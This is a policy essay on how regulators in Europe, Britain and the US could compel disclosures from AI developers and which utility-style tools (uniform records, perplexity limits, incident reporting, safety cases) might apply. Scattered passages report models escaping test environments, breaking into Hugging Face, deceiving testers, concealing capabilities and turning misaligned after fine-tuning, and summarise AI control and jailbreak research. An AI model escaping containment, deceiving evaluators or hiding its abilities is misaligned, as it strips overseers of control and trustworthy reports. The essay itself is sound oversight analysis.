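A continuous stream of data from the operators made the greatest difference at FERC. For ten years before that stream began, the oversight office already had a director, a mission and people who knew the markets. Ofcom has no equivalent stream. Under commitments that Ofcom (2026) accepted in May, X sends it figures on illegal hate and terrorist content every quarter for a year. For most other questions, Ofcom's officials have to send a demand for information or open an account. An AI authority could receive incident reports or usage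 statistics regularly, but somebody would first have to decide what to collect. FERC knew that it wanted bids, prices and positions, whereas there is no settled list for a general-purpose model.

Unlike the ICC's telephone work, each successful expansion had a group of people whose main job was the new subject. Such a group seems necessary, since nobody at a regulator learns a new field in the time left over from rail cases. But it was clearly not enough, because FERC's office had its own staff from 2002 and still lacked written procedures a year later.

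Time is probably the hardest condition to meet for AI. The Bundesnetzagentur needed less than a year to apply a familiar method to electricity grids and more than three to introduce a less familiar one. Ofcom took about five years to go from selection to full enforcement, and FERC needed a decade to build its surveillance. Electricity auctions changed during that decade, but a surveillance screen written in 2012 could still be useful in 2015, whereas an evaluation that separates strong AI models from weak ones may stay useful for only months.

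These cases were also picked partly because they went reasonably well, so the features they share may not explain the success. The FCC's telephone investigation of the 1930s had money, powers, staff and four years, yet afterwards the commission still struggled to keep its knowledge up to date. FERC seems to have differed from the FCC in that it kept receiving data and had paid staff who kept reading it.

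None of the three regulators had to judge a product whose behaviour its makers could not fully explain. A power trader knows why he made a losing trade, and may have told a colleague in an email that investigators can demand. A grid company can say what its transformers cost. Even in the Grok case, Ofcom is mainly judging what X did about the images. If a regulator asks an AI developer why its model deceived a tester, the engineers may answer honestly that they don't know, and their files won't contain an explanation either.

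## What regulators can compel AI developers to disclose

An AI developer's files record which tests it ran, what it found and who decided to release the model, though they may not show why the model deceived a tester. European regulators can already demand many of these records. What they can obtain depends on whether the law treats the product as a model, an AI system or an online service, and most of their powers begin only when a company puts it on the market.

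### The powers compared

National authorities such as the Bundesnetzagentur draw their powers from the AI Act, the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation and, in Germany, the KI-MIG. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models come from Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Ofcom's powers come from the Online Safety Act. The FCC and FERC have much older powers over telephone companies and energy utilities.

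| | Bundesnetzagentur (AI systems) | AI Office (general-purpose models) | Ofcom (online services) | FCC and FERC (carriers and utilities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anything relevant to compliance | Anything needed to assess compliance | Anything needed for its online safety work, even if the company must first produce it | Accounts, contracts and reports |
| Training data | Full access for high-risk systems | Only through a general request | Only through a general request | No specific power |
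| Source code or weights | Source code of high-risk systems, as a last resort | Source code, and possibly weights | Can watch algorithms at work | No specific power |
| Live access for testing | Yes, also remotely | Yes | Yes, and can order the company to run a test | Radio equipment (FCC), market data (FERC) |
| Interviews | Not in the EU's list of powers | Not in Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | Yes, by subpoena |
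| Site inspection | Yes, without notice | Not in Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, including audits | Yes, of regulated companies' records |
| Highest fine for withholding information | €50,000 under the KI-MIG | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million | Varies, and courts can enforce subpoenas |

EU legislators wrote Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation mainly for physical products such as toys and toasters. An inspector can demand technical documents, arrive at a factory unannounced, buy a sample under a false name and take it apart. The KI-MIG adapts these powers to software. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, authorities can inspect products and examine samples through a programming interface or other remote access. Officials may enter business premises during normal working hours, and at other times only to prevent urgent danger to the public.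 Authorities may also share a company's trade secrets with each other if a case strictly requires it, so the Bundesnetzagentur could compare evidence with the cartel office.

For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also gives regulators full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. Under Article 74(13), regulators can get source code only if they give reasons and show that they need it to assess compliance. They must also have exhausted the checks they can make with data and documents, or found them insufficient.

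This order of priority makes sense for most products. A hiring tool's source code may describe a standard neural network used by thousands of other programs, while how it ranks applicants depends on its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. An official would usually learn more from the training data than from the code. If nine-tenths of the successful applicants in the data were men, an inspector with a spreadsheet could see why the tool might favour men and which test to request next. But providers of hiring tools don't have to prepare the required documentation until December 2027, so inspectors may have no file to examine before then.

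Under Germany's KI-MIG, a provider that withholds information about a high-risk system, or refuses access to its logs, faces a fine of up to €50,000. If it gives an authority false or misleading information, Article 99 of the AI Act allows a fine of up to €7.5 million or one per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large company may therefore risk a smaller fine by withholding damaging information than by falsifying it. The Bundesnetzagentur still has some leverage, because it can impose repeated coercive payments, and a provider that won't demonstrate that its product complies risks one of the Act's larger fines. The agency cannot fine public bodies.

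A company can also delay disclosure by challenging some demands in court. A bank that challenges BaFin's demand for information about its AI must still comply while the case is pending, and the same rule applies to AI in radio equipment and medical devices. But the KI-MIG has no such rule for hiring tools, so an objection will normally suspend the Bundesnetzagentur's demand unless the agency orders immediate enforcement and justifies the order.

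The AI Office has broader rights over general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance, and set the deadline. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can then demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is probably wide enough to cover weights, but the AI Office would be unwise to ask for a copy. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model and strip out its safeguards, so it is safer to test the model on the developer's computers.

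Ofcom's powers suit software best, although Parliament wrote them with social networks in mind. With seven days' notice, Ofcom can require a company to run a test and let Ofcom officials watch the results remotely. It can question managers and employees, audit the company and, like the Financial Conduct Authority, order a skilled person's report at the company's expense. Withholding information can be a crime, and a senior manager may be personally liable for it.

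These threats work less well against a company with nothing to lose in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its demands for information. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and it was already suing Ofcom in an American court. The leading AI developers have British offices and paying customers, so they have more reason to comply.

In the United States, the FCC can inspect telephone companies' records and summon witnesses, and FERC has similar powers over electricity utilities and gas pipelines. The FCC's power to fine companies survived a challenge in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the agency in its attempt to punish AT&T and Verizon over customers' location data, as Bode reported on Techdirt. But AI developers are neither telephone companies nor utilities. FERC could ask a utility for everything it knows about the AI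 model that schedules its power plants, but the utility might know very little about how the developer trained the model.

### How uniform accounts work

A right to see records is worth less if every company keeps them differently. Utility regulators dealt with this problem by prescribing uniform accounts.

Suppose two electricity companies each replace 1,000 old poles at $800 apiece. The first records the $800,000 as maintenance, so all of it counts as a cost this year. The second records it as an investment and spreads it over 40 years, at $20,000 a year. The second company looks far more efficient, although both did the same work.

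Under FERC's accounting rules, a company can't choose whether to record spending as investment or maintenance. Replacing a whole unit of property, such as a pole, counts as investment, and repairing a minor part counts as maintenance. Companies also have to use numbered accounts. The cost of poles and towers goes into account 364, while political lobbying goes into account 426.4, which regulators normally keep out of customers' bills. Officials can therefore find lobbying costs without reading every invoice, but somebody has to check a sample, because a company could record a lobbyist's fees as engineering consulting.

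AI developers' test results have a similar problem. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a cyberattack each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task in one attempt, its chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts is about 65 per cent. Two developers could test the same model honestly and publish different figures, and a regulator comparing them would think that one model was much more dangerous.

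A uniform record for model evaluations would therefore have to state the test conditions:

| What the developer records | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on | The tested model may differ from the one in use |
| The number of attempts and how they produce the score | One developer reports 10 per cent and another 65 |
| The time, computing power and tools allowed | A poor set-up can make a capable model look harmless |
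| Every run, including abandoned ones | The developer can leave out the worrying results |
| Whether the model could have seen the tasks in training | A high score may only show a good memory |
| Who ran the test, and who paid | A reader can't judge the tester's independence |

The record of an incident would include when it began, when and how the company noticed it, which version of the model was involved, which safeguard failed and what harm resulted. It would also need to include the amount of use in the same period, because twenty dangerous answers in a thousand conversations are much worse than twenty in ten million. Near misses belong in the record too, since a safeguard that failed without hurting anyone may fail again.

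A common format cannot make two different tests comparable, but regulators should be careful about prescribing the tests themselves, because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. A utility pole, by comparison, does much the same job in 2026 as one did in 1936. The conditions in the table should last longer than any particular test because they apply to almost all of them.

Matt Schruers, the head of a technology industry association, said at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026 that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An audit does need a standard, but legislators could require developers to record test conditions now, because that doesn't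 require agreement on which results are safe enough.

### The FCC and a national disclosure standard

The FCC, an American utility regulator, came close to working on such a format. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered excessive. In Section 6 (Federal Register, 2025), he directed the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws.

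The FCC was a curious choice because it would have been designing a reporting system for an unfamiliar industry after giving up much of its own. It had prescribed telephone companies' accounts since the 1930s, but in 2017 it allowed the largest ones to use ordinary financial accounting instead.

The proceeding also depended on the Commerce Department, which had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The FCC's 90 days would start only when the list appeared. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had still not published it.

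Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, responded to the order by saying the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. It had apparently not opened one by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the order itself, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), from August, includes a proceeding on AI robocalls but none on AI developers' disclosures. This is only weak evidence that the FCC had not opened one, because the printed agenda leaves out rules without a significant effect on many small businesses.

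On 30 September 2025, the FCC voted unanimously to ask whether state and local rules, including those on AI, slow the expansion of wireless and wired networks (Bonner and Tate, 2025, *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*). The comment period for the inquiry into wired networks closed that December. The FCC has since listed among its achievements proposed rules on how states and cities regulate the construction of those networks.

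Those rules rely on section 253 of the Communications Act, which forbids states from effectively preventing anyone from offering a telecommunications service. Carr has suggested that section 253 might also reach state AI laws. That argument could conceivably work against a state that banned AI from managing mobile phone masts, but it is much harder to see how a law that makes OpenAI publish its safety policies prevents anyone from offering phone service.

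Twenty-three attorneys general told the FCC that its question about AI laws "reaches far beyond the FCC's authority" and was too vague to give states fair notice, according to comments published by the California Attorney General. FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez called the authority "dubious at best", according to the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight. The FCC can override state rules for a communications service only if it has jurisdiction over that service, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

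The advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that the FCC's long dispute over broadband weakens its case further. Chatbots reach their users over the internet, and since the court ruling of January 2025 the FCC has had little power even over the companies that provide the connection. Carr had opposed the broadband classification that would have given the FCC more power. A federal appeals court held in 2019, in a case about state rules for internet providers, that the FCC cannot override state law in an area it has no authority to regulate.

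The executive order also directed Commerce to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. If courts accepted this First Amendment argument against a state, developers could use it to defeat the FCC's disclosure standard. A requirement to send test results confidentially to a regulator would probably be easier to defend than a requirement to publish opinions about risk.

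Congress could settle authority with a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Under a summary Trahan published in November 2026, stricter state laws would stand. But a statute would not supply expertise, and at the December panel Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, questioned whether existing federal agencies have enough to oversee AI.

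### A suspicious chatbot in three countries

Suppose a regulator hears that a patient user can get past a chatbot's safeguards and have it explain how to make a biological weapon.

In Germany, the next step depends on who developed the model. If the same company made both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office is in charge. The Bundesnetzagentur can report its suspicion to the office and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will act. The AI Office can demand the developer's safety tests and its records of how it built the safeguards, then test the model if that information is inadequate. Its small evaluation unit should be able to interpret the results, with help from outside experts on the biology.

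If a German company has built a chatbot on another firm's model, the Bundesnetzagentur can start investigating immediately. Its staff could open an account under a false name, ask dangerous questions and save the answers. They could also demand the company's own tests and the standing instructions it gives the model. But the company may not know how the other firm trained the model. The AI Office must supply such information within 30 days only for investigations of high-risk systems, which don't include ordinary chatbots.

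That classification also limits which rules apply. The AI Act's detailed rules on risk management, accuracy and robustness cover high-risk systems, while the main requirement for an ordinary chatbot is that users know they are dealing with a machine. The Bundesnetzagentur could prove that the safeguards fail and still struggle to name a rule that the German company has broken. If the underlying model is among the most powerful, its developer must reduce serious risks, but the AI Office enforces that duty.

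The Bundesnetzagentur's staff could tell that the chatbot had answered, but they would need a biologist, preferably one with a security clearance, to judge whether its instructions would work. The German government also planned 13 posts at the federal cybersecurity office for its duties under the law. Staff there might be able to explain how users get around the safeguards, but they would also need a biologist to assess the instructions.

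Ofcom would first have to show that the Online Safety Act covers the chatbot, which it probably does if the chatbot searches the web. It would also have to connect the chatbot's answers to an offence that the Act covers, such as one under terrorism law. Ofcom could then demand documents, make the company put the dangerous questions to the chatbot while officials watched, and appoint a biosecurity expert as the skilled person. It would have a good chance of understanding the results, because its staff already design simple chatbot tests and the expert could judge the science. The test could take place within weeks, though the Grok case suggests that a decision would take much longer.

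No American utility regulator could compel a chatbot's developer to answer its questions. The FCC might have a case if the chatbot made automated phone calls, but not over what it told someone on a website. The FTC has more useful powers, because it can order companies to write special reports without first accusing them of anything. It typically gives them about 45 days. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into seven chatbot operators, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, S&P Global reported. To punish a developer, the FTC would have to show something like a false promise about safeguards. Its lawyers know how to do that, but they would need outside help with the safeguard tests and any biology involved.

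California might learn of a problem sooner, because its 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But a safeguard that failed without hurting anyone would probably not count as a critical incident.

### Models that never reach the market

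In all three countries, the regulator had a chatbot that its staff could try. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. A model can do damage without any customers. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, starting from a test environment.

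The AI Act mostly excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, a model counts as being on the market if its developer sells a product that includes it. The recital makes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

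Both sides could make a good argument about whether the exception applies. If an internal model writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot, the AI Office could say that the model is essential to the product. The developer could reply that the model is a tool, like any other software its engineers use, and that the engineers could write the code without it. If the engineers all work in San Francisco, the developer could add that nothing has happened in the EU.

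The AI Office may learn about some models early, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the computing threshold at which the Act presumes a serious risk. This duty applies to models that the developer plans to sell in Europe, but it is doubtful whether it applies to models that the developer intends to keep for itself.

National powers don't fill the gap. Germany's KI-MIG covers AI systems but not models, and Britain's Online Safety Act exempts services that a business runs only for its own staff. A developer may not have to tell any regulator when it gives a model to thousands of its own engineers, even though a German start-up must submit a test plan before it tries a far weaker hiring tool on 50 volunteers under real conditions.

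California's law goes further than the European ones on this point. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state depends on the developer's own assessment, and a summary can leave out a lot, but the law at least addresses internal use. A federal disclosure standard that covered only public models and overrode state law could have ended this requirement.

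Utility regulators have less trouble with unfinished products because their powers apply to the company as a whole. FERC's uniform accounts include Account 107, for construction work in progress, so a half-built power plant appears in a utility's books years before the plant sells any electricity, and officials can ask why it is late or over budget.

An AI equivalent would be a confidential register of the models that a developer is training or using internally. For each model, it could list the computing power used so far, how many employees have access, what the model may do without human approval, and the latest test results in the standard format. Without something like this, regulators' other powers are of little use, because regulators cannot demand test results for a model they do not know exists.

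Developers could reasonably object that such a register would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. The register wouldn't need to contain weights or training methods, though, and one well-protected body could hold it instead of 27 national authorities. Internal models change constantly, so the law would have to define when a new version needs its own entry. Utility accountants could help write that definition, since they have argued for a century about when a repaired power plant counts as a new one. They could also spot a missing entry or an unexplained change in a figure, but a different team would have to decide whether test results were alarming enough to stop a training run.

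## Which regulatory tools work on AI models

A regulator that can see a developer's test results still needs a rule for acting on them. Utility regulators have many such rules, from price formulas to safety cases, but each relies on facts that people in that industry take for granted, such as that a kilowatt-hour from one power station is as good as one from another. Fewer such facts hold for AI models.

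### Price and access rules

To control a price, a regulator needs a unit of service and costs that stay stable while officials add them up. An electricity grid has both, because its customers buy electricity by the kilowatt-hour and its poles last about 40 years. A small mistake in one year's depreciation therefore does little damage before the next review.

AI developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Developers split text into tokens differently, and one model may use many more tokens than another to solve the same problem. Customers want the finished job, and its price changes quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test for about 40 per cent of what the older GPT-6 Astra cost, so a price ceiling based on the older model would have been about two and a half times the newer model's cost.

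The cost side is harder because the regulator must guess how long a model will sell. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model. If the regulator assumes five years of sales, customers should pay $200 million of that a year. If a better model replaces it after six months, they should have paid the full $1 billion by then. This guess could outweigh everything else in the formula, and holding a separate hearing on it for every model would create a backlog like the Federal Power Commission's backlog of gas cases.

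The main scholarly case for utility-style rules on AI doesn't depend on setting prices for AI models this way. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes AI as a stack of markets, including chips, cloud computing and models, several of which a few companies dominate. A company that is strong in one market can favour its own business in the next. For example, a cloud company that also develops models could charge rival developers more for computing. Utility law has remedies for this, such as forbidding a company to own both businesses or making it serve everyone on the same terms. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warned that concentration can discourage investment, make it easier to harm users, and threaten national security.

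Access rules suit cloud computing fairly well. Companies rent chips by the hour, data centres last for years, and the FCC has long experience of making telephone companies sell lines to their competitors. The market for models is less settled. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman restated the antimonopoly case after the Chinese firm DeepSeek launched a model that he said matched or beat those of much larger American companies with a fraction of their resources. If a small newcomer can do that, models look less like a natural monopoly than power lines do.

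These rules affect who can buy computing and on what terms, but none of them makes a model safer. If they worked well, more developers could afford to train powerful models. A duty to serve everyone could be harmful if it applied to the models themselves. A phone company has to connect any customer who pays, but a developer whose model can break into a hardened network has good reasons to refuse some customers. Legislators could let developers refuse dangerous customers, but the regulator would then have to judge who is dangerous. Competition might still help safety indirectly, because smaller companies would find it harder to lobby against safety rules.

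### Limits on perplexity

Radio regulators limit a transmitter's power in watts. This works because any competent engineer with a calibrated meter gets the same reading, more power generally causes more interference, and the manufacturer can't lower the reading without weakening the transmitter.

OpenAI has proposed a similar limit for AI models. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Then

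loss = average of −ln *p* over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictors score lower on both measures. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

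Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose an initial limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

Different developers' scores are not directly comparable yet. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one developer splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. This is fairly easy to correct, for example by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using the same test passages for everyone.

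Making the score track what a model can do is harder. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's own models on Anthropic's capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes a similar gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to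 reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could make a model's loss look worse, at almost no cost, without weakening it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to write the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would never reach the limit. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

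A perplexity limit could also change what developers work on. Kaplan expects them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues worry that developers would keep inventing better training methods while they waited, then advance very quickly once the limit was relaxed. They still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because an imperfect standard can improve. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

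Legislators have so far mostly used a simpler quantity, the number of operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on advanced models applies from 10²⁶. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶. If California counts operations in the same way, its law does not cover those models.

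### Equipment approval and software updates

Before a company sells a phone or a router in the United States, it generally has to have the device tested at a private laboratory that the FCC recognises. A private certification body then reviews the results and grants approval. The FCC gets directly involved only with new kinds of technology, which can wait several months in the queue, according to its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026). When the FCC created the system in 1998, it expected to free up staff for enforcement.

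The FCC requires a review of the private bodies' credentials at least every two years. Certification bodies must also retest samples of products already on sale, and an applicant can break the rules by making a careless false statement, even without meaning to deceive. In June 2026 the FCC moved to stop recognising a Chinese laboratory whose identical test reports had apparently supported 33 device approvals, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted the falsification and blamed its review staff, according to the FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026).

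An official could have caught this laboratory by comparing its reports, without owning a radio meter. A regulator could check AI evaluations for copied data just as easily, and software could do most of the searching.

The FCC has recently put much of its effort into finding out who owns the laboratories that test devices. In October 2026 it voted to bar, from December 2028, laboratories in countries that do not accept American ones on equal terms (Evertiq, 2026, *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*). In November it removed another Chinese laboratory from its testing program because of a state-owned stake (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*). Laboratories in the United States and its partner countries tested only about 16 per cent of newly approved devices in 2024. A regulator that relies on outside testers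 can therefore find that most of them are in countries it does not trust.

Equipment approval assumes that the product on sale is the one the laboratory tested, and software made this harder to guarantee. The FCC's *Software Defined Radios* (2001) explains that a manufacturer used to need a new approval to change an approved transmitter's frequency or power, but that newer radios could change both by loading a program. Under the current rule, in eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment*, nobody has to file anything for a software update that doesn't affect radio emissions. But if an update takes the frequency range, signal type or maximum power outside the approved values, the manufacturer must test the device with the new software and wait for acceptance before loading it.

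A stricter rule on changes can block updates that protect customers. In October 2025 the FCC stopped equipment on its national security blacklist from using its simplified procedures for changes, including such software updates (FCC, 2026). In March 2026 it acknowledged that this would block changes even to routers it had approved before blacklisting them (FCC, 2026). It had to waive the ban for drones and then for routers, and it has extended both waivers until at least January 2029 (FCC, 2026). An AI regulator that froze a model after approval would make the same mistake, because the developer could not repair a faulty safeguard.

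The radio rule is a good model for AI in principle, but it depends on knowing which changes matter. A radio engineer can check three properties, whereas an AI developer can change a model's behaviour by training it further, rewriting its standing instructions or giving it a new tool, and the effects may spread far beyond the intended change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, which tests of its programming alone would have missed.

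Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale can describe planned changes in advance, so they don't need a new assessment for each one. This is useful for a hiring tool that retrains on new applications every month. Applying the same approach to a general-purpose model would require standard tests that reliably detect unplanned effects, and nobody has such tests yet.

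### Outage reports and AI incidents

American outage reporting depends on numbers that a company can calculate before it knows the cause. Since 2004, the FCC's basic rule for telephone companies has covered outages that last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect at least 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes). A half-hour outage that affects 30,000 customers just meets that threshold. The company must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage, send an initial report within 72 hours and send a final one within 30 days. Outages that affect emergency calls have separate thresholds.

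Electricity companies have one hour to report an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for more than 15 minutes to the Department of Energy, and six hours to report that more than 50,000 customers have lost power for at least an hour.

AI rules have mostly used harm as the trigger and allowed days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives developers of the most powerful models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. A faster system could use thresholds like these, which are only illustrative:

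| Event | Threshold | First notice |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets out of a test or training environment | None | 2 hours |
| Someone copies a model's weights without permission | None | 2 hours |
| A safeguard against highly dangerous requests stops working | 1 million requests answered without it | 24 hours |

The last row works like user-minutes. If a filter fails for 40 minutes on a service that answers 50,000 requests a minute, the developer has answered two million requests without it. Nearly all of those would be harmless, but the developer can report the total without first finding the harmful ones. The first row would cover events that involve no customers. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment.

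Outage reporting also works only if companies notice their failures. Customers soon complain about a dead phone line, but an AI agent that quietly copies files may look as if it is doing its job. If the reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers a failure, one that monitors its models badly has less to report, so the rule would also need to require monitoring. A utility regulator could handle the reports with staff who understand evaluations, and it already knows how to follow up on late ones.

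### Reliability standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, writes the rules for keeping the North American power grid stable. Its standards were voluntary until Congress gave them legal force in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off about 50 million people. The blackout happened partly because power lines in Ohio sagged into untrimmed trees. A NERC standard now sets minimum distances between branches and major lines.

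A team of industry experts normally drafts a standard, and companies, large customers and public bodies comment and vote on it. The standard needs a weighted two-thirds majority, then the approval of NERC's board and FERC. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't rewrite the text. NERC and six regional organisations audit the companies and propose fines, which FERC can review. The maximum fine is more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

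This would suit an AI regulator in terms of expertise, because the people who run the systems write the technical rules and officials only have to judge them. It works on the grid partly because one careless company can black out its neighbours, so most of the companies voting on a rule benefit if it is strict. AI developers depend on each other much less, and there are so few leading ones that they could easily act together to outvote everyone else or block a rule.

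The EU had independent experts draft its code of practice instead of putting it to a vote among developers. The experts took comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups, and published the code in July 2025. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they then have to show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

Industry-drafted standards are also slow. After a winter storm in February 2021 froze power plants and left millions of Texans without electricity, the main new standard for protecting plants from the cold did not take effect until October 2024. Regulators should therefore use this method for duties that change slowly, such as protecting model weights from theft, isolating test environments and keeping records of tests. They should not use it for lists of dangerous abilities, which would be out of date before they came to a vote.

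### One failure in a billion hours

Railways have to show that a change is safe before they use it to carry passengers. Under the EU's common safety method, a company planning a change first decides whether it is significant, considering how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the technology is, and how easily the company could monitor or reverse the change. If it is, the company lists the hazards and must show that it controls each one by following recognised standards, matching a comparable system that is already safe, or estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body checks the work and writes a report.

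For a direct estimate, the method sets numerical targets for technical equipment. A failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths should happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. The target is no more than once in ten million hours if the failure could kill only a very small number of people.

The stricter rate is too low to confirm by observing trains in service. With a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, an observer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years of continuous running for one piece of equipment.

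Engineers calculate the rate from the parts instead. Suppose a signalling system has two computers that each give a dangerous wrong answer once in 100,000 hours, and trains stop if the computers disagree. If their faults are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. This calculation does not work for software mistakes, because two copies of the same program make the same mistake. For software, railways rely on a strict development process in which engineers write down what the program must do and test it against every requirement.

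Most of these assumptions do not hold for a general-purpose model. Its developers cannot list everything it should do or trace each answer to a written requirement. A second model is a weaker check than a second computer, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. It is also unclear what would count as an operating hour for a model that answers thousands of people at once.

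A popular chatbot could get enough use. If 100 million people each used it for ten minutes a day, they would reach three billion hours in about six months. But the developer would have to notice every dangerous failure, including those that users kept to themselves. The result would also hold only if people kept using the chatbot as before, and attackers deliberately look for requests that nobody has tried. By the time the developer had collected the data, it would probably have replaced the model.

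### What AI safety cases have achieved

Recent work on AI safety cases has concentrated on making a sound argument, which doesn't have to end in a failure rate. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, describes a hypothetical company that wants to use an AI agent internally and must show that the agent would not leak sensitive data. The company assumes that the agent might try. One team trains models to steal data in a copy of the workplace, while another team uses safeguards to try to stop them. The argument holds only if these models are about as good at stealing as the real agent could be, the safeguards work as well in practice as in the test, and the company allows a margin for error.

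*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) sets out a way to estimate the risk of misuse from public chatbots. Testers measure how much work it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many people would put in that much effort and how much harm the model would help them do. This gives a regulator numbers to question instead of a vague promise, though the estimate of how attackers behave is much less reliable than the measurement of the safeguards.

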